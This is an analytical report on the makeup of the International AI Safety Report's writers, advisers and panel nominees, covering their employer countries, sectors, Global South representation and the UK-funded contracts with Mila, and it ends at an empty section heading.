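# Who wrote and advised the International AI Safety Report: countries, employers and the influence of Global South nominees

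## What the report is and who does what in it

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks and runs today's chatbots and agents. It covers the capabilities of these systems, their risks and ways to manage those risks. It makes no policy recommendations. The UK government commissioned the report after an international summit in 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner. Two full editions have appeared, in January 2025 and February 2026.

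Governments present the report as a shared international understanding of AI, and the UK has likened it to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. How accurate these descriptions are depends a good deal on who drafts the text, who only comments on it, and where those people work.

### From Bletchley Park to the second edition

The report began at the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries there agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. The UK alone, as host, chose Bengio as Chair. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) includes both the agreement and the announcement that the UK had commissioned Bengio.

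Accounts differ on how many countries are involved in the report. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, counts 28 plus the European Union. The UK government's web page for the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), gives the figure as 30. The difference is Mexico and New Zealand, which have seats on the report's advisory panel but did not sign the summit's declaration in November 2023.

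In February 2024 the UK renamed the project the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety and presented a 32-member advisory panel in a press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, followed in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul. In its foreword, Bengio (2024) promised to add further evidence and viewpoints in the final version, which came out on January 29, 2025, ahead of a summit in Paris.

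Two short Key Updates came out before the second full edition. *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), covered capabilities and appeared on October 15. An update on safeguards and risk management followed on November 25, according to the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025). The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out on February 3, 2026, shortly before a summit in India. It concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out the bias, privacy, copyright and environmental questions that the 2025 edition addressed.

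### Who appoints whom

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the rules for the process in February 2024. Formally, they apply only to the interim report and the first full edition, and they call for a review before any later one. By autumn 2025, the update log on the web page that hosts them, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), showed only one change, a new list of panel members. The 2026 edition describes much the same division of labour, so the 2024 rules remain the best guide, though it is unclear whether every clause still holds.

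**The Chair**, Bengio, makes the final decisions on the report's scope, writers and wording. The rules contain no procedure for choosing or replacing a Chair.

**The writers** draft the text, and Bengio appoints them. Here, "writers" includes anyone listed as a scientific lead, lead writer, chapter lead, core writer or member of the writing group. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and 24 other members of the writing group.

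**The senior advisers** are researchers, many of them eminent, who advise the writers and review drafts. Bengio picks them too. In 2026 they included Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

Each of the 30 nations that the UK invited to Bletchley may nominate one person to the **Expert Advisory Panel**, and so may the EU, the UN and, since the first full edition, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). These nominees advise the Chair and comment on drafts, with limited procedural rights if they disagree. The UK government also expects them, but not the writers, to "share and promote the findings" at home, according to its July 2025 membership list, *International AI Safety Report*. The US nominated someone for the first edition but does not appear on the 2026 panel.

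**The Secretariat** runs the process. It recruits the writers on Bengio's behalf, advises on the makeup of the writing group, assembles the panel and collates the panel's comments. In 2026 it consisted of nine people at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and five at Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded. The UK has agreed to keep providing the Secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home for it.

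**Outside reviewers**, who belonged to none of these groups, commented on drafts. For the 2026 edition, subject specialists reviewed early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The acknowledgements list 30 civil society organisations, 18 companies and 71 individuals as reviewers. The writers and the Chair decided which comments to use.

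Two people in the 2026 edition, Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, fit none of these groups. They had led the writing of the interim report, and the 2026 edition lists them as "Advisers to the Chair" for the planning phase and as consultants after that. Counting them as writers would overstate the size of the drafting team, and senior advisers had a different job, so the table gives them their own row.

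| Role | Who chooses them | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | UK government | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Writers | Chair | 17 | 30 | 33 |
| Senior advisers | Chair | 26 | 32 | 24 |
| Advisers to the Chair | Not stated | – | – | 2 |
| Nominees on the panel | Governments, EU, UN, OECD | 32 | 33 | 32 |
| Total | | 76 | 96 | 92 |

### What the headline totals contain

The official totals were not all counted the same way. The interim report's headline figure of 75 experts matches its list only if Bengio is left out, while the January 2025 figure of 96 matches only if he is counted. The UK government rounded the 96 up to 100.

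The 2026 figure is harder to reconstruct. Bengio and colleagues credit "over 100" experts with guiding the report, but their contributor list has 92 people outside the Secretariat, and the publication record also lists 92 authors. Adding the 14 Secretariat staff gives 106, while adding the 71 individual reviewers instead gives 163. The figure seems more likely to include the reviewers, because Secretariat staff administer the process and are unlikely to count as independent AI experts. This is a guess, since the report, its abstract and its press release all use the phrase without a breakdown.

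The announcements are often wrong about what the people did, which matters more than a gap of eight or so people. In January 2025 the UK's press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, described "100 world-leading AI experts put forward by 30 countries", together with the UN, the EU and the OECD. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) described 96 experts "nominated by 30 countries" and the same three organisations. In fact, governments and international organisations nominated 33 of the 96. The UK picked Bengio, who picked the other 62.

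The same mistake appeared a year later in *International AI Safety Report Released, Warning of Growing Global Governance Gaps*, from CEPIS, a federation of European computing societies. The piece credits the second edition to more than 100 experts "nominated by governments and international organisations", but there were only 32 nominees.

Sources also disagree about who wrote the report. On its page for the first edition, the UK government describes the report as "written by 100 AI experts", but further down it says a group of academics wrote it with guidance from "world-leading experts". The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026) announced the second edition as "authored by" over 100 independent experts. But in that edition, Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team had "over 30 members", which matches the list, and that the panel gave "technical feedback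 only".

From the start, the organisers have distinguished between drafting the report and being credited for it. The UK government's 2023 summary of the Bletchley summit described a writing group of academics under Bengio and an international panel to advise them. Bengio, writing about the interim report on a personal website, likewise separated the 32 nominees and 26 senior advisers from the rest of the team. There is still some case for calling the nominees authors, since large scientific collaborations often give that credit to people who drafted none of the text. The 2024 rules promise writers and senior advisers shared credit as contributors, and the citation for the 2026 edition follows the same custom by including every nominee.

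Descriptions of the 2026 edition also differ on who controls its content. In the body of the report, the "independent writing team" under the Chair has full discretion over the content. In the abstract of the publication record, Bengio and colleagues introduce the more than 100 contributors and then give "these independent experts collectively" the same discretion. Someone who read only the abstract would conclude that a nominee from Kenya or Indonesia had as much say over the text as a lead writer, but the 2024 rules do not give them equal say.

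Thirty writers drafted the first edition under Bengio, with advice from 32 researchers he chose and 33 nominees of governments and international organisations. It is a coincidence that the number of nominating countries was also 30.

### Counting rules

The counts in the following sections include each person once per edition, under the role given in the printed contributor list. Where web pages differ from that list, the counts follow the list, because the web pages contain some mistakes. For example, the UK government's July 2025 panel list gave South Korea's nominee, Kyoung Mu Lee, the job title of Nigeria's nominee, an adviser to a communications minister. The interim report lists Lee at Seoul National University.

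For writers and senior advisers, "country" means the country where their listed employer has its headquarters. For nominees, it means the country whose government nominated them, regardless of their employer. A few cases require a judgment call.

- **Several affiliations.** The person counts once, under the first institution on the list. In the 2026 list this affects only Bengio, whose three institutions are all in Montreal.
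- **"Independent".** Two writers in 2026, Stephen Clare and Girish Sastry, have no listed employer. They count as writers but drop out of country percentages, which leaves a base of 31. Putting them back in could move any such percentage by about six points at most.
- **International bodies.** The nominees of the EU, the UN and the OECD form their own category. Assigning them to Belgium, the US and France because of where the offices are would be silly. Intergovernmental employers of advisers, such as the International Monetary Fund in the interim report, get the same treatment.
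- **Professional associations.** These go to the country of their headquarters. Clara Neppel, a senior adviser in 2026, is on the list under IEEE, an engineers' association with members worldwide and headquarters in the US, so Neppel counts under the US despite working from its European office.

The four-region share, a recurring summary figure, is the percentage of people with a listed employer whose employer is in the US, the UK, the rest of Europe or Canada. Counting Neppel under Europe instead of the US would not change it, which is one reason to prefer it to finer splits.

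The lists give names and institutions but not citizenship, birthplace or place of education, so they don't show nationality. Guessing it from names would be worse than not knowing. A researcher from India at a Californian university counts under the US, which can make a group look less international than its members' backgrounds suggest. Affiliations do show where people work, and so which institutions and research communities surround them while they write.

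By contrast, the UN's new scientific panel on AI publishes a country beside each member's name. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, under Ethiopia. The employer rule used here would count Tadesse under the US, where Microsoft has its headquarters, and a rule based on place of work would count Tadesse under Kenya.

### What "Global South" means here

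"Global South" has no agreed boundary, and where it is drawn changes the results. The main definition here is the members of the Group of 77, the bloc through which developing countries negotiate at the UN, plus China. Of the 30 nations entitled to a panel seat, 12 meet this definition: Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

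The Global South can also be defined by income. Under the World Bank classification in force when the 2026 edition came out, 11 of the 30 countries were low- or middle-income. That is almost the same total as under the other definition, but Chile, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates drop out as high-income countries, while Mexico, Türkiye and Ukraine come in. Only eight countries qualify under both definitions.

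In the smaller groups, one person can noticeably change the result. Four of the 24 senior advisers in 2026 worked at institutions in the Global South by the Group of 77 definition: two at Tsinghua University in Beijing, one in Brazil and one in Chile. The income definition gives three, because it excludes Chile. The Gulf states and Singapore pose a more basic problem, because they belong to the developing countries' group at the UN but are rich, and their governments have money to spend on AI that Rwanda's does not. The number of Group of 77 seats is a fair measure of how far the panel reaches beyond the Western alliance and its partners. The income definition is better for the narrower question of whether poorer countries had a voice, and later sections give its result wherever it differs.

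## The countries where the writers work

More than half of the writers of the January 2025 edition worked for American institutions. In the 2026 edition, British institutions employed as many writers as American ones, and perhaps more, depending on which country one obscure employer belongs to. Across both editions, only two writers had a listed employer outside Europe, the US and Canada. Both worked for institutions in China, including Hong Kong, and one had left by 2026.

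The table follows the printed contributor lists from Bengio's interim report (May 2024), the UK government (January 2025), and Bengio and colleagues (February 2026). The interim team is a useful baseline because it shows where recruitment started.

| Employer country | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 16 | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Canada | 2 | 2 | 2 |
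| Germany | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Netherlands | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Switzerland | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| No listed employer | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 30 | 33 |

Each full edition had writers from institutions in seven countries, with France replacing Switzerland in 2026. The other 23 of the 30 nations entitled to a panel seat had no institution represented among the writers, including 11 of the 12 nations in the Global South. Neither edition lists a writer with an employer in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

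Some rich countries with a lot of AI research are missing too. No writer in either edition worked for an institution in Japan, South Korea, Israel or Australia. The pattern is therefore only partly a divide between rich and poor countries.

The number of writers at Global South institutions fell from two to one under the Group of 77 definition. Leila Khalatbari, who worked at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, left, while Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, stayed. Under the income definition the number was one both times, because the World Bank treats Hong Kong as a separate, high-income economy.

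### Employers that are hard to place

Most of the employers are universities or well-known institutes, and placing them takes little judgment. Three of the 2026 writers are less clear-cut.

Raymond Douglas is listed under Telic Research, with no country. The Decoder's *Study warns*, a news story about a paper Douglas co-led on the gradual loss of human control over society, also gives his affiliation as Telic without naming a country. The table puts Telic under the UK, which is a guess. Without Telic, the UK and the US tie at 11 writers each. If Telic is American, the US leads 12 to 11.

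Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar work for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Forethought is a non-profit company based in Oxford, according to its *About us* page, so both count under the UK. But it also has office space for its researchers in Berkeley, California, and lets people work remotely. If writers were counted by where they work, one or both might count under the US.

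So the UK's one-person lead is too uncertain to support a conclusion, but the larger change in the two countries' shares is less sensitive to doubtful placements. With the placements in the table, the American share of writers with a listed employer fell from 55% to 35%, while the British share rose from 17% to 39%. If all three doubtful writers were counted under the US, its share would still have fallen to 45% and the UK's would still have risen to 29%.

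### Two measures of concentration

The four-region share comes straight from the first table.

- **January 2025:** 30 writers minus one independent leaves 29. The US, the UK, the rest of Europe and Canada had 16, 5, 4 and 2 of them, which makes 27 of 29, or 93%.
- **February 2026:** 33 writers minus two independents leaves 31. The four regions had 11, 12, 5 and 2 of them, which makes 30 of 31, or 97%.

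The interim report's figure was 15 of 17, or 88%, so the share has risen twice in a row. The level is better evidence than the trend, because only two people were ever outside the four regions. The first increase came from adding writers inside those regions, and the second came mostly from Khalatbari's departure. If Telic Research turned out to be outside the four regions, the 2026 figure would be 29 of 31, or 94%, almost the same as in 2025.

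The 2026 share would also have fallen to 30 of 35, or 86%, with only four more writers, one each from institutions in Africa, Latin America, South Asia and Southeast Asia.

The second measure is the sum of squared country shares, which economists call the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. For a team of $N$ writers with $n_i$ of them in country $i$, it is

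$$H = \sum_i \left(\frac{n_i}{N}\right)^2$$

$H$ is the chance that two writers drawn at random from the list, with the same person allowed to come up twice, work in the same country. It would be 1 if every writer worked in one country, and one seventh, or about 0.14, if the writers were spread evenly over seven.

For January 2025, the squares of 16, 5, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 add up to 295, and dividing by 841 (29 squared) gives 0.351. For February 2026, the squares of 12, 11, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 add up to 279, and dividing by 961 (31 squared) gives 0.290. Leaving Telic out gives 0.284. Counting Telic as American still gives 0.290, because the two largest countries swap counts.

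The team became more diverse by this measure but slightly less diverse by the four-region share. Both results can be right because the index depends only on how evenly the writers are spread over countries, not on which countries they are. Moving a post from Boston to London would lower the index as much as moving it to Nairobi, if Britain and Kenya had the same number of writers to begin with.

The improvement, a fall in the ordinary index, came almost entirely from a more even split between American and British employers. With the US and the UK counted as one country, the index instead rises from 0.541 in January 2025 to 0.565 in February 2026. The sum of squares for the other countries is 14 in both years. Together the US and the UK had 72% of the writers in 2025 and 74% in 2026.

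| Measure | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers with a listed employer | 17 | 29 | 31 |
| Four-region share | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| Sum of squared country shares | 0.384 | 0.351 | 0.290 |
| The same, with the US and UK as one country | 0.453 | 0.541 | 0.565 |

The right measure depends on the concern. There is less reason in 2026 to fear that American institutions dominate the drafting, because no country has a majority any more. The four-region share is the better measure of whether institutions in the Global South took part in the drafting, since the index is close to useless for that question.

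### Who stayed, who left and who joined

All 17 people who wrote the interim report stayed on for the January 2025 edition, and 13 other writers joined them. In the next round, only 13 of those 30 writers stayed, and 20 new ones joined.

| Employer country | January 2025 | Left | Joined | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 1 | 8 | 12 |
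| Canada | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Netherlands | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Switzerland | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No listed employer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 17 | 20 | 33 |

Five of the 13 who continued have American employers: Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper, Anson Ho, Sayash Kapoor and Jessica Newman. Four have British ones: Sam Manning, Vasilios Mavroudis, Elizabeth Seger and Nicole Wheeler. The others are Philip Fox in Germany, Lucia Velasco in the Netherlands, Ng in China, and Girish Sastry, who has no listed employer. Only Wheeler's listing changed between the two editions, from the University of Birmingham to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British research funder. The team therefore became less American and more British because of who left and who joined. American institutions lost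 11 writers and gained six, while the UK lost one and gained eight.

Most of the writers who left had been there from the start. Only four of the 17 interim writers (Bommasani, Casper, Mavroudis and Ng) were still writing in 2026, compared with nine of the 13 who joined for the January 2025 report. Ten of the original 17 had American employers, and eight of those ten left, which accounts for much of the American decline.

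Every writer with a listed employer who joined after the interim report worked in one of the four regions. There were 12 such people in the first full edition and 19 in the second, or 18 if Telic doesn't count. Khalatbari and Ng both joined for the interim report in early 2024. The lists show no one from an institution outside the four regions joining in the two rounds of expansion and replacement since then.

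Five of the 17 who left were still involved in the 2026 edition. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann became advisers to the Chair, and Ben Garfinkel, Theodora Skeadas and Tobin South commented as informal reviewers. The other 12 do not appear in the edition's contributor list or acknowledgements: Tamay Besiroglu, Yejin Choi, Danielle Goldfarb, Hoda Heidari, Khalatbari, Shayne Longpre, Mantas Mazeika, Julian Michael, Chinasa Okolo, Deborah Raji, Emma Strubell and Florian Tramèr. Nine of these 12 had American employers.

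The 2026 edition gives no reasons for the departures. Its narrower scope may have played a part. It dropped the section on the global divide in AI research and development, along with bias, privacy and other subjects, so people who specialised in those areas would have had less to write. Some may have changed jobs or no longer wanted to take part. The lists do not show who wrote which section, so these explanations are hard to test.

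The British increase also has more than one possible explanation. The Secretariat staff at the UK AI Security Institute may have recruited people they already knew. But their colleagues at Mila could have done the same, and the number of writers with Canadian employers stayed at two. The increase could also reflect where specialists in frontier risks work.

### The leading roles

A headcount gives equal weight to a lead writer and the author of a few pages. Accounting for rank within the team gives a different view of which countries matter.

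In January 2025 the scientific lead, Mindermann, was at Mila in Montreal, and the lead writer, Privitera, was at the KIRA Center in Berlin. Neither worked for an American or British institution, although 21 of the 29 writers with listed employers did. In 2026 there were nine people in leading roles, counting the lead writers, chapter leads and core writers. One of them, Stephen Clare, had no listed employer. The other eight break down as follows:

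- **France (2):** Carina Prunkl at the research institute Inria, and Malcolm Murray at SaferAI.
- **Germany (2):** Maksym Andriushchenko at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, and Fox at the KIRA Center.
- **United States (2):** Conor McGlynn at Harvard and Nestor Maslej at Stanford.
- **Canada (1):** Shalaleh Rismani at Mila.
- **United Kingdom (1):** Ben Bucknall at Oxford.

Half of these eight worked for French or German employers, which had only four of the 31 writers overall. The British increase was almost entirely among ordinary members of the writing group, who made up 11 of the 12 writers with British employers. No one with a listed employer outside the four regions has held a leading role in any edition. Ng has always been an ordinary member of the group.

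The difference in workload can be large. In its *Call for applications* (2024), published on February 16, Mila sought section writers for the interim report. It wanted each writer to draft one or more sections of one to ten pages and revise them after comments from the panel and others, in one or two weeks of full-time work that March. Central writers would edit each section between drafting and revision. Later editions may have used other terms, but they kept a similar structure. The University of Cambridge, for instance, credits Tiancheng Hu, a doctoral student and its only member of the 2026 writing group, with co-writing the section on current capabilities.

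When a country has only one writer, that writer's role matters a good deal. A section writer can choose which studies to discuss in a few pages and how to discuss them, but the leads and the Chair are more likely to determine the report's structure, its executive summary and how much weight it gives each risk.

### The 2025 key updates

The new team published two short updates between the full editions. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 writers. Of the 15 with an employer, six work in the UK, three each in the US and Germany, and one each in France, Canada and the Netherlands. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 writers. Of the 11 with an employer, four work in the US, three in Germany, two in France, and one each in the UK and Canada.

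Ng worked on neither update, so the four-region share was 100% both times, and neither team had anyone from outside Europe and North America. Yet the sum of squared shares, which is lower when the spread is more even, was about 0.25 for each update. That is lower than in any of the larger reports.

The number of writers working in Britain dropped from six to one within six weeks, but the teams were small, so the change may not mean much. The two updates had different subjects, and the leads presumably chose writers to suit them. Everyone who wrote for an update is also listed as a writer in the February 2026 edition, except Privitera and Mindermann, whom both updates list in the writing group as interim leads. The February list seems to be the most recent, so there is no sign yet of a change in recruitment for a third edition.

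### Employers and origins

All of these figures are about institutions. How much would they change if they were about people's backgrounds instead?

In 2026, 30 of the 31 writers (97%) worked in the four regions, but this doesn't tell us their nationalities. The share could be much lower if writers were counted by origin. If ten of the 30 came from elsewhere, it would be 20 out of 31, or 65%. If 15 did, it would be 48%.

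The interim report and the January 2025 edition, for example, both list Chinasa Okolo at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, so the employer rule counts Okolo under the US. Citizenship, birthplace or family background might give a different answer, and the three might also give different answers from one another. Only Okolo's own account could settle the matter. Placing Okolo outside the four regions would lower the January 2025 share from 27 of 29 to 26 of 29, or 90%.

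Employers' pages give limited help in establishing nationality. The Cambridge announcement about Hu gives a field of study and a section title, but no nationality. Forethought says it expects to be able to sponsor British or American work visas for most research roles, so a job there is not evidence that Davidson, Hadshar or anyone else on its staff holds a particular passport.

Affiliations also change, so each country count reflects only the month when its list went to print. Mindermann appeared as independent in October and November 2025, and as an adviser at Mila in February 2026. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) listed Mindermann at the University of Cambridge and Casper at Harvard rather than the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the safety report had listed Casper for years. Mindermann's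 new listing would move one person from Canada to the UK, while Casper's would not affect the country count.

The organisers seem to have thought more about writers' origins than their employers. In the 2024 call, Mila encouraged applications from "citizens of countries that may be underrepresented in AI policy discussions". A Kenyan citizen at Stanford would count by that standard, so the organisers may have come closer to their own goal than it appears from the table.

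But the same call also required applicants to be close to finishing a doctorate or have equivalent experience, and to be associated with a leading academic programme or an AI civil society organisation. The work was due only weeks after the call went out. These conditions favour people who are already in well-connected places and can make time at short notice, whatever their nationality.

Counting writers by origin would also leave the most important gap, which is in the participation of institutions in underrepresented countries. A writer who grew up in Lagos and works in Washington may know a great deal about Nigeria that colleagues do not, which could improve a draft but would not give a Nigerian university or research institute any part in writing it. The lists give only one employer for almost every writer, so some may hold a second, unlisted post at such an institution. Mila's invitation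 to citizens of underrepresented countries did not require such a post, and the organisers could have met its aim entirely with people already working in Boston or Oxford.

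## The writers' employers, sectors and funders

Universities and research institutes employed 69% of the writers with a listed employer in the January 2025 edition and 58% in the February 2026 edition. Think tanks and other non-profits employed most of the rest. Neither edition lists an AI company as a writer's employer.

The lists name each writer's institution but leave out an important funder, the UK government, which paid for work on the report itself through contracts with Mila.

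### Sorting the writers by sector

The table sorts writers by the institution printed beside their names in the lists from the UK government (January 2025) and Bengio and colleagues (February 2026).

| Sector | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 17 | 14 |
| Research institutes | 3 | 4 |
| Non-profits and think tanks | 9 | 12 |
| Government bodies | 0 | 1 |
| Companies | 0 | 0 |
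| No listed employer | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 33 |

The research institutes are Mila, the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) and, in 2026, Inria and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen. Universities alone employed 59% of the writers with a listed employer in the first edition and 45% in the second. The government body is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Nicole Wheeler joined between the editions. Inria is also a public body, but it does research, while ARIA mainly funds research.

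Some of these placements are debatable. Both editions list the Alan Turing Institute among their civil society reviewers, and classifying it that way here would move one writer in each edition from research to non-profits.

A bigger problem is that the lists don't give the employers' legal form. Telic Research, Apollo Research and Concordia AI are in the non-profit row because of the kind of work they do. If all three were companies, non-profits would have had 9 of the 31 writers in 2026, or 29%. Only Concordia was on the 2025 list, and moving it would leave non-profits with 8 of 29, or 28%. So the non-profits' growth depends on how one classifies these three small organisations, but the decline of universities and research institutes does not.

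Turnover explains much of that decline. Of the 20 writers at universities and research institutes in the first edition, seven stayed for the second, including Wheeler, as did five of the nine at non-profits. Of the 20 newcomers, 12 were from universities and research institutes, seven were from non-profits and one, Stephen Clare, was independent.

British non-profits employed two writers in 2025 and seven in 2026, if Telic is British. That increase accounts for five of the seven writers that British employers gained. Universities held nine of the 11 places that went to American employers in 2026.

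In 2026, non-profits employed a smaller share of the leading writers than of the whole team. Two of the eight leading writers with a listed employer, Malcolm Murray and Philip Fox, worked for non-profits.

### The employers that recur

No single institution dominates the team. The 29 writers with a listed employer in 2025 came from 21 institutions, and the 31 in 2026 came from 28. Fourteen institutions appear in both editions. The next table lists every employer with at least two writers in either edition, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had the same writer, Sam Manning, in both.

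| Employer | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 3 | 1 |
| Stanford University | 2 | 2 |
| University of California, Berkeley | 2 | 1 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 2 | 1 |
| Mila | 2 | 1 |
| KIRA Center | 2 | 1 |
| Epoch AI | 2 | 1 |
| University of Oxford | 1 | 2 |
| Forethought | 0 | 2 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 1 | 1 |

MIT went from three writers to one, probably because the second edition had a narrower scope. Two of the three worked at the MIT Media Lab. According to the lab, Tobin South led the 2025 sections on privacy risks and methods for protecting privacy, and Shayne Longpre led the one on copyright. The 2026 edition left those subjects out, and neither South nor Longpre wrote for it.

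Several of the non-profits are little known outside AI policy. The KIRA Center is a think tank in Berlin that works on AI risks. Epoch AI collects data on trends in AI, such as how much computing power developers use. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), in Britain, studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. Its specialties include threat modelling, the regulation of frontier AI and relations between the US and China.

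The newcomers in 2026 included SaferAI, which works on risk management for AI developers; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour; and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks. Other writers worked at think tanks with a much wider remit. Demos, in London, and the Carnegie Endowment each employed one in 2026, and the Brookings Institution employed one in 2025.

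At least nine of the 12 non-profit writers in 2026 worked for organisations that deal mainly with AI or with extreme risks that include it. These organisations employ people who already follow the literature on frontier risks, an obvious reason to recruit from them for a report on that subject. Their staff may also be more likely than, say, a labour economist at a general think tank to assume that these risks deserve a lot of attention. Employer data can't show whether any such assumption affected the text.

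Five institutions that employed writers in 2026 were also among that edition's civil society reviewers: the Carnegie Endowment, GovAI, SaferAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Alan Turing Institute. In 2025 only GovAI and the Alan Turing Institute had both roles. Someone other than the writer may well have done the reviewing, but comments from a writer's own institution are a weaker outside check than comments from elsewhere.

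### Ties to AI companies

The writers included no company employees, and this was at least partly deliberate. In its 2024 call for section writers for the interim report, Mila asked for people "not employed at commercial companies". AI companies could still review drafts. It is unclear whether the same condition applied when Bengio chose 20 new writers for the second edition.

A condition of that kind covers only a person's current job, so it doesn't rule out having worked for an AI company, consulting for one, owning shares in one or receiving a research grant from one. The contributor lists don't record these ties either, so readers couldn't tell a writer who left OpenAI a month before joining the team from one who had never worked in industry.

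People move between these non-profits and AI companies, apparently with ease. GovAI told applicants in a 2025 job advertisement, *(Senior) Research Editor*, that its alumni had gone on to influential roles at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as in governments and universities. This describes GovAI's former staff in general and is not evidence that Manning, its only writer on the report, has any link to those companies.

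In the January 2025 list, the organisers noted that two senior advisers, Pascale Fung and Olubayo Adekanmbi, had contributed before taking up roles at the AI companies Meta and EqualyzAI respectively. No writer's entry has such a note in either edition, perhaps because there was nothing to report or because the organisers only added a note when someone changed jobs during the work.

The label "Independent" is the least informative. It applied to Girish Sastry in both editions and to Clare, one of the two lead writers, in the second. Readers therefore know less about Clare's employment than about almost any ordinary team member's.

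### Who paid for the writing

Writing for the report was paid work from the start. Mila's 2024 call promised successful applicants compensation and credit as co-authors. The clearest account of the later arrangement is *International Resource* (2025), a procurement notice from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The department wanted an outside organisation to "source, onboard, contract, employ and pay" the people needed to produce the 2026 edition, and it chose Mila without a competition.

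The contract was worth £720,000. According to the award notice, Find Tender's *International Resource*, the department made its decision on May 19, 2025, and expected the contract to run from June 3, 2025, to March 31, 2026. That period covers both key updates and the second full edition.

An earlier contract, worth £200,000, covered the interim report and the first full edition. The UK government also awarded it to Mila without a competition, on the grounds that only Mila could supply the service for technical reasons. According to the notice, the contract was dated August 16, 2024, three months after the interim report came out.

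Only part of these sums went to writers, because the second contract also covers graphic designers, proofreaders, language reviewers and a copyeditor. If the 33 writers had received all £720,000, they would have averaged about £22,000 each, so the real average from this contract must be lower. The notices don't give a breakdown or show whether every writer accepted payment.

DSIT justified choosing Mila by citing the institute's expertise and Bengio's position. It argued that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio as Chair, and that hiring them through "Yoshua's organisation" would create a direct link.

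There is a good case for paying the writers through Mila, because it puts an institute in another country between them and the ministry. If civil servants had hired the writers directly, the UK government would have employed them while they assessed evidence that bears on its policies.

But it also concentrates a lot of power in one place. Bengio, as Chair, has power over the team and the text, and Mila, the institute he founded, employs and pays the writers. A writer who disagreed with him would have no separate employer within the project to turn to. Most writers have a main job elsewhere, which makes them less dependent on Mila. The two independents may have had less financial security, though their listing doesn't show what other income they had.

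Mila has public funders of its own. According to BetaKit's *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file*, it received $36 million from the Québec government in February 2026 to sustain its AI research, and was later negotiating with Canada's federal government for an amount that the AI minister put in the tens of millions. Neither sum was for the safety report, but the word "independent" fits Mila only loosely, because governments fund much of its work even though it is outside government.

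### What a count by employer hides

The same problem affects the non-profits, because separate research groups may rely on the same donor. The contributor lists don't include funders, so it is unclear how many of the 12 non-profit writers in 2026 worked for organisations that shared a major donor.

Counting the writers by funder instead of employer could make a big difference. In 2026 no employer had more than two of the 31 writers, or about 6%. If, hypothetically, six of the 12 non-profit writers worked for organisations with the same main donor, a count by funder would link that donor to 19% of the team, three times the share of the largest employer. The count by employer would be the same whether the true number was none or all 12.

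A donor who wants more research on extreme risks from AI could influence the report without contacting any of its writers, by funding organisations that do this research. When the report's organisers later look for specialists in those risks, many of the qualified people would work at places the donor helped to build. That would affect who is available to write, and perhaps which questions seem most important to them, without compromising anyone's honesty.

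University researchers also depend on outside grants, so a writer at Stanford and one at a small think tank could have the same funder while counting under different sectors. Sorting by sector shows what kind of institution a writer works in and whether that institution sells AI, but it is much weaker evidence that the writers' interests are independent of one another.

The UK government is the only funder on record that the writers share. The second edition's 33 writers fall into 28 groups by employer, but they might all fall into one if grouped by who paid for the drafting.

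### The Secretariat and the Crown

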